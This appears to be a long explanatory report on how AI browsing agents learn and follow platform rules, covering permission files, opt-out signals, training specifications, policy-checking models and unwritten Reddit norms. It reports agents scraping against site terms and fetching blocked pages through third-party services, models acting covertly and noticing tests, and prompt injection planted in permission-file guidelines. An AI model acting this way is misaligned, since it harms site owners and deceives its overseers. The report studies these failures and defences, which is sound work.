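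A simplified file for the hobby forum could look like this:

```
{
  "metadata": {"schema_version": "1.0", "last_updated": "2026-12-01"},
  "resource_rules": [
    {"verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true},
    {"verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#reply", "allowed": true,
     "modifiers": {
       "human_in_the_loop": true,
       "rate_limit": {"max_requests": 3, "window_seconds": 3600}}},
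    {"verb": "click_element", "selector": ".private-message",
     "allowed": false}
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {"directive": "MUST",
     "description": "State in each reply that an AI agent wrote it."},
    {"directive": "MUST NOT",
     "description": "Advertise products.",
     "exceptions": "MAY name a shop if a member asks where to buy."}
  ],
  "api": [
    {"type": "openapi", "endpoint": "/openapi.yaml",
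     "description": "Search and read threads"}
  ]
}
```

Suppose a member has asked which control chip fits an old locomotive, and the shop's owner tells the agent to answer. Before opening any page, the agent's software fetches the platform's policy file and checks that it is valid. The file lists an API for searching and reading threads, so the agent uses it to find the question. The API doesn't support posting, so the agent has to reply through the browser.

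The software gives the model the two guidelines along with the task. The model drafts an answer and adds a line saying that an AI agent wrote it. It must also decide whether mentioning that the shop sells the right chip would be advertising. The exception doesn't strictly apply, because the member asked what fits and didn't ask where to buy it. A cautious model would name the chip and leave out the shop, but another might reasonably include the shop's name as helpful, and no program can settle this by checking the page.

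The model then tries to submit the reply. The browser software looks up the rule for that form before passing on the command. The form is open to agents but requires a human's confirmation, so the software shows the draft to the owner and waits. If the model tries to send a fourth reply within the hour, or clicks on the private-message button, the software blocks the command regardless of the model's conclusions.

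Browser software can enforce the resource rules, but following the guidelines depends on the model's judgement. A check in the software would stop even a model like Qwen3 Max, which kept scraping although its prompt included the terms, because the software would make the final decision.

The file would also help with two of the difficulties that agents have as newcomers. An agent that forgets everything between sessions can reread the file each time, so the moderators need to write a correction only once. The rate limit gives honest agents a safe speed without revealing the threshold that triggers the forum's spam filter, since the forum can set the public limit well below that threshold.

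However, each agent's software counts only that agent's replies. If the agents of 200 shops each post three times an hour, the forum gets 600 replies an hour even though every agent has complied. The forum also can't tell whether a human approved a reply, because the confirmation happens on the owner's computer.

### Other formats and their status

Several other policy files address different questions, mainly what AI companies may do with a site's content. The table shows each one's status in late 2026.

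| Format | What a site can express | What it can't express | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which addresses a named visitor may fetch | Purposes, conditions, actions on a page | Standard since 2022 |
| llms.txt | Which pages a language model should read | Any restriction | Community proposal |
| ai.txt | Whether AI may train on, index or summarise parts of a site | Limits on clicking, rate limits, human approval | Community proposal |
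| IETF AI preferences | Whether AI systems may use content for purposes such as training and search | What an agent may click, post or buy | Drafts |
| Shared training signal | A refusal of AI training by all crawlers | Everything else | Draft with the backing of four large companies |
| terms.txt | Access and price for each path and purpose | Which buttons an agent may click | Prototype |
| agent-permissions.json | Permitted actions and their conditions | What may happen to the data afterwards | Proposal with reference software |

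An llms.txt file is a kind of table of contents, with short descriptions and links to simplified versions of important pages. It could help the shop's agent find the forum's rules, but the format has no way to state them. An ai.txt file can state rules, even for individual parts of a page, but they concern how AI systems process the content. Marro and colleagues point out that a site can't use it to stop an agent from pressing a button.

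The IETF's work on AI preferences has taken longer than its organisers hoped. The group planned to deliver its specifications by September 2025, but its final call for comments that month drew a response it had not expected, according to *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (IETF, 2025). By March 2026 it had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary, according to the IETF minutes. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), had just two categories. A site could write `train-ai=n, search=y` to refuse the use of its content for training generative models but allow its use for search. A newer draft also treats the use of content in AI answers separately, according to the Japanese guide *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (AI観測ラボ, 2026).

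This vocabulary is of little use to the shop's agent, which is neither training a model nor running a search engine when it reads a thread to reply to it. Under the August draft, the forum's preference would count as "unknown", and Keller and Thomson deliberately let the recipient decide what to do in that case.

A simpler signal has attracted much more support. At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would honour a common way for sites to refuse AI training. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, explains that a site writes an ordinary group of robots.txt rules but uses a label naming the purpose in place of a crawler's name, so site owners would no longer have to list every company's crawler. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the proposal has no official standing at the IETF but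 could become the standard in practice, since all four companies have committed to support it by 2027.

The companies don't all interpret the signal the same way. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google also applies it to grounding, the use of web pages to support Gemini's answers. At Anthropic, a rule that names ClaudeBot overrides the general signal. The specification.website page *robots.txt for AI crawlers* warns site owners that the signal states a preference about training and doesn't block crawlers.

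Chowdhury's terms.txt is the only one of these formats whose designer also built a way for the site's own server to enforce it. The owner can allow, refuse or charge for access to each part of a site, depending on the purpose. The sample file sets a price of one cent for each premium article an agent fetches for a subscriber, and refuses access for collecting training data. Like robots.txt, the file only states the owner's terms, but the server can require each request to carry a cryptographic signature and a stated purpose, and can respond with a price or a refusal before delivering anything. In tests, these checks added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds per request.

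The server still can't tell whether the stated purpose is true. An agent's operator could sign a request that says it is reading an article for a user, then later train a model on the text. Chowdhury accepts that only audits and contracts can deal with this. The design also doesn't stop scrapers from reading a site's public pages without signing their requests.

### Objections to permission files

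Nothing forces an agent to obey agent-permissions.json. Marro and colleagues say the file is meant for agents that would follow the rules if they knew them, and that sites could then concentrate their defences on the rest. They expect most agents to comply once the popular software libraries check the file by default, because a developer would have to switch the check off on purpose. They point to the major search engines, which have generally followed robots.txt for decades.

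The Duke experiment only partly supports this optimism. It suggests that large companies with a reputation to protect mostly comply, while obscure operators often don't. Search engines also depend on the goodwill of the sites they index, whereas a price-checking agent can collect a competitor's prices whether or not the competitor approves. The file is therefore most likely to work for agents from well-known companies, and for sites that can hinder agents that ignore it.

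Many sites are currently hard to access even for agents that identify themselves. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent a declared bot and a declared headless browser to 555 merchants' sites, and at 105 of them neither could read the home page. A permission file is useless to an agent that the site's firewall blocks, so a site that publishes one also has to adjust its firewall, which takes more work than uploading a text file.

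Attackers could also use permission files for prompt injection, which is text meant to make an agent follow its author's instructions instead of the user's. Action guidelines are an attractive place for such text because agents are supposed to obey them. For example, a dishonest shop could write that agents MUST tell their users it has the lowest prices. Marro and colleagues recommend treating the file as untrusted, keeping its rules separate from the user's instructions and limiting its influence on critical actions. They argue that permission files create no fundamentally new danger, since any web page can already contain malicious instructions.

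The claim is supported by reasoning rather than an experiment, and it may be too optimistic. An agent can protect itself against ordinary pages by treating their text as information, never as a command. A permission file requires an exception to this rule, and attackers will try to exploit that exception.

An agent can reduce the risk by letting the file restrict its actions on that site but never add new ones elsewhere. For example, it can safely accept a limit of three replies an hour, but it should ask the user before following a guideline to send the user's address somewhere or recommend a product. Restrictions can also be abusive, for instance if a shop forbids agents to report its returns policy, so the agent should tell its user which rule restricted it.

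Sites that depend on advertising have little reason to publish a file that welcomes agents, because even a well-behaved agent doesn't look at advertisements. Marro and colleagues concede this and suggest that such sites charge for access instead. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, has blocked agents by default since September 2026 from pages with advertising on new sites, unless the owner opts out.

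Cloudflare figures that Chowdhury collects show why publishers are unhappy. In mid-2026, Google's crawlers fetched about five pages for every visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's fetched several hundred and Anthropic's nearly two thousand. These ratios mostly reflect crawling for training, not agents doing tasks for users, and they come from a company that sells tools for blocking and charging bots. Still, a hobby forum that pays for its server with advertisements has good reason to hesitate to let agents read everything.

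Files also go out of date. If the forum redesigns its pages and the reply form is no longer labelled "reply", the rule matches nothing and no longer makes the software ask the owner. Marro and colleagues have written a program that crawls the site and generates the file from plain-language policies, and an operator could run it after every redesign. This would keep the selectors correct, but someone would still have to update the policies when the terms of service change.

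Chowdhury cites an audit of 14,000 domains by Longpre and colleagues, which found that sites' robots.txt files and terms of service frequently contradicted each other. When an agent finds such a contradiction, it would be safest to follow the stricter rule and tell the user. Keller and Thomson's draft also favors the stricter preference when preferences conflict, although a specific agreement with the site can override them.

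### The precedent of P3P

Websites have tried machine-readable policies before. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, became a recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2002. A website would publish a file stating which personal data it collected and why. The visitor's browser would compare the file with the visitor's preferences and warn of any conflict, so visitors wouldn't have to read privacy policies.

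Writing an accurate policy took effort, and most sites gained nothing from it because few browsers read the files. Microsoft's Internet Explorer was the main exception. By default, it blocked certain cookies from other companies, such as advertisers, unless they sent a short version of the P3P policy in standard codes. These companies therefore had a strong reason to send a policy but no reason to make it accurate, since the browser couldn't check it.

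In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined the short P3P privacy policies of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid policy, which people had recommended online to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies. The invalid policy worked because the browser ignored codes it didn't recognise and checked only for objectionable ones. For a time, Google sent a statement that "this is not a P3P policy", and the browser accepted that too. Microsoft eventually dropped support for P3P, and the W3C declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

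P3P's history suggests that adoption depends mainly on the software that reads the files. Sites published policies when a dominant browser required them for cookies to work, and hardly any did otherwise. Similarly, a few companies supply the models behind agents and much of the software around them. If these companies made their agents check agent-permissions.json by default, sites would have a reason to write that file. Their joint support for the training signal shows that they can coordinate, at least on a single yes-or-no question.

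Sites have less reason to lie in a permission file than they did in a P3P policy. A P3P policy was a site's promise about its own conduct, and the site could benefit from lying. A permission file states what the site wants from its visitors, so the site has every reason to be accurate. But if sites show fewer CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell humans from bots) to agents that declare themselves compliant, developers will be tempted to declare compliance and ignore the rules, much as websites once did with P3P to get past Internet Explorer. A site would have to watch what agents do, for example by adding a link that its file forbids agents to click and seeing which ones click it.

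## Training models and checkers to follow platform rules

An agent consults terms of service and policy files while it works. Its developer can also train it beforehand by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. The agent then brings what it has learned to every platform, including those that publish nothing a machine can read.

A developer could try to teach a model particular rules, the habit of looking rules up, or a general disposition to behave like a considerate guest. Each needs a different kind of training and has different weaknesses.

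### Rules, habits and dispositions

A developer could teach a model the content of platforms' rules by collecting them and training the model on thousands of questions about them, such as whether a marketplace lets sellers list the same item twice. The model could then recall a rule without fetching it, even on the many sites that block automated visitors from reading their terms. This makes sense for rules that many platforms share and seldom change, such as bans on fake reviews.

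Other rules change too quickly. United Airlines' new terms for agents are one example, and AI companies revise their own rules too. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions since September 2023 of Anthropic's policy on how customers may use Claude. The fourth version treated automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use that required human review and disclosure of AI's role. The fifth, in force since November 12, 2026, removed such content from the high-risk list. A model that had memorised the older text might still apply both requirements.

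Rules also differ by region. For example, Google has limited a change in its search rules to certain regions. A model would have to learn which version applies where, and the agent would have to determine which region's rules apply to its task. The web may contain too little about a small hobby forum's rules for a model to learn them, and the model may apply the rules of a similar forum instead.

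A developer could teach a model to look up rules by having it practise on test sites and rewarding it for finding the relevant rule and following it. If the rules vary between sites, memorising them doesn't help. The reward must depend on what the model does after reading the rules. A model rewarded just for opening the terms will learn to open them and then ignore them, much as GPT-5.2 did with robots.txt in ScrapeBench. Many of the test sites must also permit the task, or the model will learn to always refuse.

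A disposition is broader, because the developer trains the model to care about the people its actions affect and expects it to work out for itself that it shouldn't flood a small server or pass off an advertisement as advice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, explains why the company generally prefers this approach. It accepts that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and leave less room for manipulation. But rules don't cover every situation, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Claude had struggled to apply the company's earlier guidelines to new ones.

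Askell and colleagues also worry that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it something broader. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. By the same reasoning, a model trained to stop whenever a page mentions bots might become evasive in general and over-refuse more often on sites that don't prohibit bots.

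However, a well-meaning agent may still not know a platform's customs. The agent that submitted code to Matplotlib could have been very considerate and still have taken the "Good first issue" label for an invitation. A considerate disposition helps most when the agent can foresee the harm, for example when a task requires ten thousand requests to a hobbyist's server. It helps much less when an act looks harmless but breaks a rule that only regulars know. It is also hard to test, because considerate people may disagree about what consideration requires.

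### What developers publish about conduct towards platforms

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new edition is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). These presumably include the norms of any forum where an agent posts, but the agent still has to discover them.

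A website's rules have little authority in this system. In the previous edition, OpenAI (2025) ranked the sources of instructions, starting with the Spec's own fixed rules, called root rules, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the application's developer and finally the user. Text that a tool returns, such as a web page, had "No Authority" by default, and the model was to ignore instructions in it unless a higher source had delegated authority to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

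This protects users against prompt injection, but it also means the model doesn't have to treat "no automated access" in a competitor's terms as an instruction. The model can still treat the clause as a fact about the situation. Ignoring it might break a law, violate a norm or get the owner's account closed, and the Spec gives the model reasons to avoid each of these.

Under the Spec, the model should also control the side effects of its actions. This principle used to be a root rule, which nobody could override, but in the new edition a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. OpenAI also added a root rule that the model should treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This helps platforms, because an agent that mistakes a live forum for a simulation has less reason to be careful.

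Another addition bars the model from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Mowshowitz discusses it together with the duty to follow instructions in letter and spirit, so OpenAI may have meant restrictions set by itself and its users. If the rule also covers websites' restrictions, it prohibits retrieving blocked pages through third-party services, as GPT-5.2 did in ScrapeBench.

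The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues make a similar distinction between principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and third parties, whose interests it should give weight to. Principals include the user and the business that built the application. For the railway shop's agent, the owner is a principal, and the forum's moderators are most naturally third parties. When a moderator writes "please stop posting links", Claude doesn't have to obey as it would obey the owner, but the message is strong evidence of what the forum's members want. A considerate agent would stop and tell the owner.

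Usage policies, by contrast, are contracts that tell customers what they may do with a model, and the company enforces them by restricting or closing accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect in November 2026, forbids manipulating the sources that search engines and AI systems draw their answers from, and gives the example of "networks of sites posing as unaffiliated sources corroborating the same claims".

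If the shop's owner asks the agent to set up twenty hobby blogs that all recommend the shop, doing so would break the policy even if every statement on them were true, because the blogs would falsely appear independent. The agent could create fifty product pages under the shop's own name without breaking the policy. Other cases are less clear and need judgement, such as a company that runs three shops under different brands and lets each link to the others.

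The same policy forbids customers to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". This is the most direct statement about platforms' rules in any of these documents, but the word "circumvent" is ambiguous. It clearly covers disguising an agent to get past a block. It less clearly covers opening one public page on a site whose terms forbid scraping, since the agent hasn't evaded anything. Anthropic also makes customers responsible for what their agents do in browsers and connected systems, and requires agents that communicate directly with outsiders to disclose that they are AI. So the shop's agent should disclose that it is AI in the forum, whether or not the forum's rules require it.

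*Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI's guidance for users of its browsing agent, prohibits spam, fake storefronts, false reviews and concealing the role of AI. It also prohibits bypassing rate limits and restrictions, but only "on our services", so it doesn't tell users whether they may bypass other companies' limits.

### How a written document becomes behaviour

A model doesn't follow a document just because its developer has published it. OpenAI researchers described one way to close the gap, called deliberative alignment, in December 2024. It uses models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and it works in five steps:

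1. The developer writes a specification for some kind of request, stating what the model should do and why.
2. A model receives the specification together with many example requests. For each one, it reasons about which clauses apply and then answers.
3. A second model, which also has the specification, grades the results, and the developer discards the poor ones.
4. The developer removes the specification from the examples and trains the model on what remains: the request, the reasoning and the answer. To reproduce the reasoning, the model now has to recall the clauses from its weights.
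5. The model answers new requests, and a judge that has the specification scores the answers. Training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The judge doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, because a model that earns points for its reasoning may learn to write what the judge likes and hide what it is actually doing.

The researchers used the method to train models on OpenAI's safety policies, which cover matters such as requests for help with crime. These models resisted manipulation better and refused fewer harmless requests.

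A developer could write a similar specification for conduct on websites. One clause might read: "Before posting, look for the site's rules on automated accounts. If they require an approval you don't have, give the draft to the user and stop." The training examples would contain forum pages, help pages and tempting shortcuts. The specification would describe what to do with a site's rules but wouldn't list them. The agent would read the current rules when it visited the site, so the specification wouldn't go out of date when a forum changed its policy.

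In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, reported how well such training carries over to unfamiliar situations. They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on a short specification whose central principle was to take no covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from the training examples. In these tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

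These are large reductions, but the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers showed that this suspicion makes covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement might disappear on a real website. The experiment also covered only one very general principle. An agent that openly scrapes a site against its terms and reports this to its user hasn't violated that principle, because it hasn't done anything covert. The experiment therefore supports training a broad disposition, but provides little evidence about training on a marketplace's forty listing rules.

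Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the company uses the constitution, a long document, at several stages of training. Claude itself produces much of the training material, including texts that help a model understand the constitution, conversations where it is relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this material.

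A model can retain the text of a document it was trained on. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values that was not in the instructions it received at the start of a session. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The constitution it later published is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of that model's published instructions. A model can therefore retain a document as long as several platforms' terms of service without having it in the prompt.

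However, a model can learn to recite a document more easily than it can learn to follow it, and once the document is trained into the weights, a developer can correct it only by training a new version of the model. Training therefore suits conduct that should be the same everywhere, such as disclosing that an agent is AI.

### A separate model that checks the agent

A developer can have a second model check an agent's actions against a policy, instead of relying on the agent to check itself. This checker receives the text of the rules and a record of what the agent has done or is about to do, and decides whether the actions comply. When a rule changes, the developer can replace the text without retraining either model. A checker could also enforce the plain-language guidelines in a permission file.

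OpenAI already uses such a check for Dots, its always-on agents that work across a user's apps. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists "a separate check before dots act".

The most detailed test of checkers for websites' rules is PolicyGuardBench, first released in October 2025. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 59,997 pairs. Each pair combines a policy with a trajectory, which is the record of the steps an agent takes in a task. A step might be "click 'My Account'" or "scroll page".

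The researchers started with 733 trajectories that an existing agent had produced on simulated websites: a discussion forum, a map service, a code-sharing site, an online shop and the shop's back office. They removed noise and rewrote every step in a uniform vocabulary. GPT-4o then proposed two or three rules for each trajectory, and filtering and removing duplicates left 2,195 rules. A typical rule forbids clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step.

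Next they matched policies with trajectories from the part of the site that had inspired each policy and from other parts. This gave more than 314,000 pairs, from which they selected a more balanced set. People labelled a sample as violations or non-violations, a larger model labelled the rest by imitating their judgements, and people reviewed the cases where the model had low confidence. About 42% of the pairs are violations.

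Wen and colleagues trained PolicyGuard-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on these pairs. It labeled 90.1% of new trajectories correctly, taking about 22 milliseconds per case. The same model without this training reached 69.0%. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did slightly better at 90.5% but took more than thirteen times as long, which matters because an agent may need a check before every click.

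Existing safety checkers failed to identify which actions break platform rules. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built to recognise dangerous content, scored 42.5%, about the same as a checker that labels every action a violation. Clicking "Delete" too early can break a platform's rules without being dangerous, so a model built to detect danger has no basis for judging it.

PolicyGuard-4B agrees with the benchmark's labels 90.1% of the time, about as often as people do. When people relabelled 287 of the pairs, they agreed with the labels 89.8% of the time. The benchmark therefore can't reliably show whether a better checker is possible. Some of the answers counted as correct may also repeat the labelling model's mistakes.

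If the test cases contain the same share of violations as the whole benchmark, the published scores imply that the checker catches about 82% of violations and wrongly flags about 4% of compliant trajectories. If an agent broke a rule in 50 of 1,000 tasks, the checker would then catch about 41 of the violations, miss 9 and wrongly flag 37 compliant tasks. Nearly half of the flags would be false, and a shop owner who had to review them all might soon stop reading them.

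The checker was almost as accurate on sites it hadn't been trained on. The researchers trained it on four of the five sites, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each site. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the training sites and 90.8% on the site left out. This suggests that the checker learned how to compare actions with a rule rather than just memorising each site's rules. But GPT-4o wrote the candidate rules for all five sites in the same clear style, with one requirement per rule. Real terms of service are longer and vaguer, and a clause such as "respect what users expect" would be much harder for the checker to apply.

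### Why a checker has to see the whole sequence

In one example from Wen and colleagues, an agent shopping for a party may buy only one cake and spend no more than 200 dollars. A checker that looks at each click separately would approve all of them, even if the agent added a second cake or bought items that were each within the budget but together cost more than 200 dollars.

Whether a post breaks a community rule often depends on what the member posted before. Suppose the hobby forum lets members link to their own shop in one post out of ten. Nobody can tell whether a link is allowed without knowing about the member's previous nine posts. Violations of a duty can be even harder to detect, because the agent commits them by not doing something. If the forum requires a label on every AI-written reply, an unlabelled draft breaks no rule until the agent posts it.

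Checking a trajectory only after it ends can be too late, because an agent can't always undo a purchase or a public post. Wen and colleagues therefore tested whether checkers could recognise violations from the first steps of trajectories, which average 9.3 steps.

| Checker | Whole sequence | First step | First three steps | First five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1% | 91.0% | 84.4% | 81.9% |
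| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 60.7% | 90.9% | 73.5% | 56.9% |

Wen and colleagues suggest that the first step often reveals the agent's intention, for example when it searches for a forbidden product, and that later harmless steps obscure it. The smallest model's results suggest a simpler explanation. It misses most violations in whole sequences, yet it scores 90.9% on first steps. Probably few trajectories contain a violation after one step, so a checker that approves everything looks accurate. The five-step figures are a better measure of foresight, and even the best checkers in the table get almost one in five of those cases wrong.

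The researchers also let PolicyGuard-4B intercept an agent's actions before they took effect, and the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. This improvement may come from only a few tasks, since the percentages would fit a test of just 49, with five successes before and eight after. The checker can stop an action that breaks a rule, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task.

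Most of the checker's remaining errors are missed violations, often of rules about running totals or conditions. Ordinary software could track some of these totals better, because it can add up the prices in a basket or count the replies in the last hour accurately even when the record is long. A developer could therefore leave the counting to software and use the model for rules that require reading.

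PolicyGuard-4B receives the policy, the actions and the type of site, but not the user's request, so a user can't use the request to get an exception. However, it can't recognise legitimate exceptions either. If United had given the shop written permission to use an agent, the checker would still flag a violation unless someone added that permission to the policy. The checker also depends on someone finding the right rules and writing them down, which nobody may have done for the customs of a small forum.

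## Inferring the unwritten norms of a community

An agent can't look up an unwritten norm, its developer can't put the norm into a training specification, and a checker has nothing to compare the agent's actions with. The agent has to work the norm out from what members do and how they react to each other. Recent experiments suggest that models are much worse at this than people, and research on Reddit shows that it is hard even for people with unusually good data.

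### What moderators remove

Reddit hosts over a million communities, called subreddits, and volunteers from each community moderate it. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, note that about half of these communities have no explicit rules. To find out what moderators enforce in practice, the researchers collected comments that moderators had removed. From May 2016 to March 2017, their program saved comments as they appeared and checked each one a day later. If a moderator had removed a comment, Reddit showed "[removed]" in its place, but the researchers still had the text. They excluded replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete these along with the original. This left 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large English-language subreddits.

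For each subreddit, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on comments that moderators had removed and an equal number they had left up. They then ran every classifier on all 2.8 million comments, including those from the other 99 subreddits, to predict whether the moderators of the subreddit it was trained on would have removed each one. They grouped the subreddits by how much their classifiers agreed, which produced six groups of 3 to 43 subreddits and left four subreddits that didn't fit in any group. Software then sorted the comments typical of each group into topics, and three people read ten comments from each topic and named the norm those comments broke.

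| Level | Where moderators enforce it | Norms found | Examples of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | Almost everywhere (at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted removal) | 8 | Personal attacks; abusing or criticising moderators |
| Meso | In a group of subreddits, but not on most of Reddit | 21 | Jokes, in a group that includes r/science and r/AskHistorians; personal anecdotes, in a group of mostly gaming subreddits |
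| Micro | In one unusual subreddit | 15 | References to historical events in r/AskReddit; high-school science theories in r/askscience |

A well-behaved agent would rarely break a macro norm, but it could break several norms at the other levels in its first reply, because some of them prohibit the habits of a polite chatbot. Moderators in some groups removed comments that only said thank you or acknowledged a good point. Other violations were excessive hedging and supporting an argument with a link to Wikipedia. Moderators in r/AskReddit also removed Wikipedia links, although the researchers found no written rule against them there.

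These lists are less certain than they look. The classifiers predicted the decisions of their own subreddits' moderators only moderately well, with an average F1 score of 71.4% (F1 penalises both missed removals and false alarms). Most of the meso and micro norms also rest on predictions about comments that nobody had posted in the subreddit in question. The sample comment for excessive hedging seems to come from an argument, so the moderators may have objected to the quarrel rather than the word "maybe". The lists miss norms that nobody breaks, because those leave no removals to study, and the norms may have changed since 2017.

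The three readers couldn't name the norm that moderators were enforcing in 32 of the 100 topics, even though they had the text of the removed comments, which a newcomer never sees.

### Why visible comments are a poor guide

An agent new to a forum can't assume that every comment moderators have left up is allowed. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) looked for violations of the eight macro norms in 97 of the same subreddits. Classifiers picked out suspicious comments from a large sample, and trained annotators checked a selection of them. Roughly 6% of comments from 2016 and 2017 broke a macro norm, as did roughly 4% of comments from December 2020. Moderators had removed only 4.9% of the violating comments in the earlier period and 10.5% in the later one.

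The survival of a comment is therefore weak evidence that a community accepts it. Suppose the railway shop's agent can't tell whether a forum forbids links to shops, and puts the chance at 50%. It then finds one such link that is still up. If the forum forbids these links and its moderators catch them at the 2020 rate, the link had an 89.5% chance of surviving anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new chance that the forum forbids them:

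0.5 × 0.895 / (0.5 × 0.895 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

So one surviving link lowers the chance from 50% to 47%, ten lower it to 25%, and about twenty lower it to 10%. At the 2016 removal rate, twenty surviving links would leave the chance at 27%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that moderators judge each link separately. If they never opened a thread, the agent learns hardly more from twenty links in it than from one.

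Removed comments would be much better evidence, but Reddit hides their text from visitors. Moderators could help honest newcomers by publishing a few examples of what they take down.

The agent can still learn something from what most members do. More than nine in ten visible comments broke none of the eight norms, so the ordinary style of a forum is fairly safe to imitate. The agent errs when it treats one unusual comment as a precedent. However, Park and colleagues counted only violations of macro norms. An honest agent is far more likely to break local norms, and the removal rate for those violations could be higher or lower.

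### A debate with a hidden condition

To infer a community's unwritten norms, an agent needs what researchers call normative competence. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the ability to discern from interaction alone, without relying on training, which norms a community enforces. According to Li and colleagues, an agent has to notice a sanction, work out which behaviour caused it, and adjust. A sanction is any unwelcome response from the community, from a ban to silence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University is an author of both papers, so their results are not fully independent.

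In the experiment Wynn and colleagues published in October 2026, a newcomer agent joins two others to answer difficult multiple-choice questions. Each agent first answers alone, and then they exchange answers and reasoning over three rounds. The two established agents share theirs only if the newcomer's last message followed their norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." Learning the norm helps the newcomer because it answers more questions correctly when it can see the others' reasoning.

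The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms that they had invented so that no model could know them already. One requires a light-bulb emoji in every message, and another requires the made-up word "drendal" in place of "and". Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watched the others at first but soon took part more often.

The newcomer ran on Gemma-3 4B, a small model, and the established agents on GPT-5 Nano. With nothing but a memory of its last ten debates, the newcomer rarely followed the norm and got fewer than 30% of the questions right. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, hardly helped. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", in which a separate model edits each message before the newcomer sends it. They compared four designs:

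- Direct Edit has the model make the message consistent with past conversations between the established agents.
- Infer + Edit has it describe the norm in words and then apply the description.
- Contrastive has it compare the established agents' messages with newcomer messages that they refused to answer.
- Theory of Mind has it keep track of what each agent seems to believe and expect.

The modules helped a lot, but results depended on the model doing the editing. Messages followed the norm 68.5% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only about 35% with Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit, the simplest design, did best on average at 61.4%. Infer + Edit reached 63.3% with Gemma but only 11.9% with GPT-5 Nano and 5.9% with Qwen, probably because one wrong description spoils every later message.

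Models succeeded 60.8% of the time on norms that required adding a symbol or fixed phrase, but only 17.2% of the time on norms that required using a word an exact number of times. This is discouraging for communities whose norms involve counting, such as a forum that lets members link to their own shop in one post out of ten. Trivial differences in the required word also mattered. Using Direct Edit, Qwen opened its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the required word. A model that understood the idea of a required opening word would presumably manage both.

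Wynn and colleagues also gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these habits along with the norm, and those that followed the norm best copied the most habits. In one debate, the norm required a lightning-bolt symbol. The module's description of the norm included the symbol, but also a star and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only habits. Newcomers whose designs took refusals into account still copied habits, but somewhat less.

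Psychologists have found that children also copy pointless actions, but do so less when copying has a downside for them. To see whether models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Most models did much worse on both the norm and the questions. With Gemma 4 31B, both scores fell by more than half. The researchers conclude that the models imitate without knowing what the community enforces. Part of the fall may have a simpler cause, since a norm about one symbol is harder to spot in a transcript full of sonnets.

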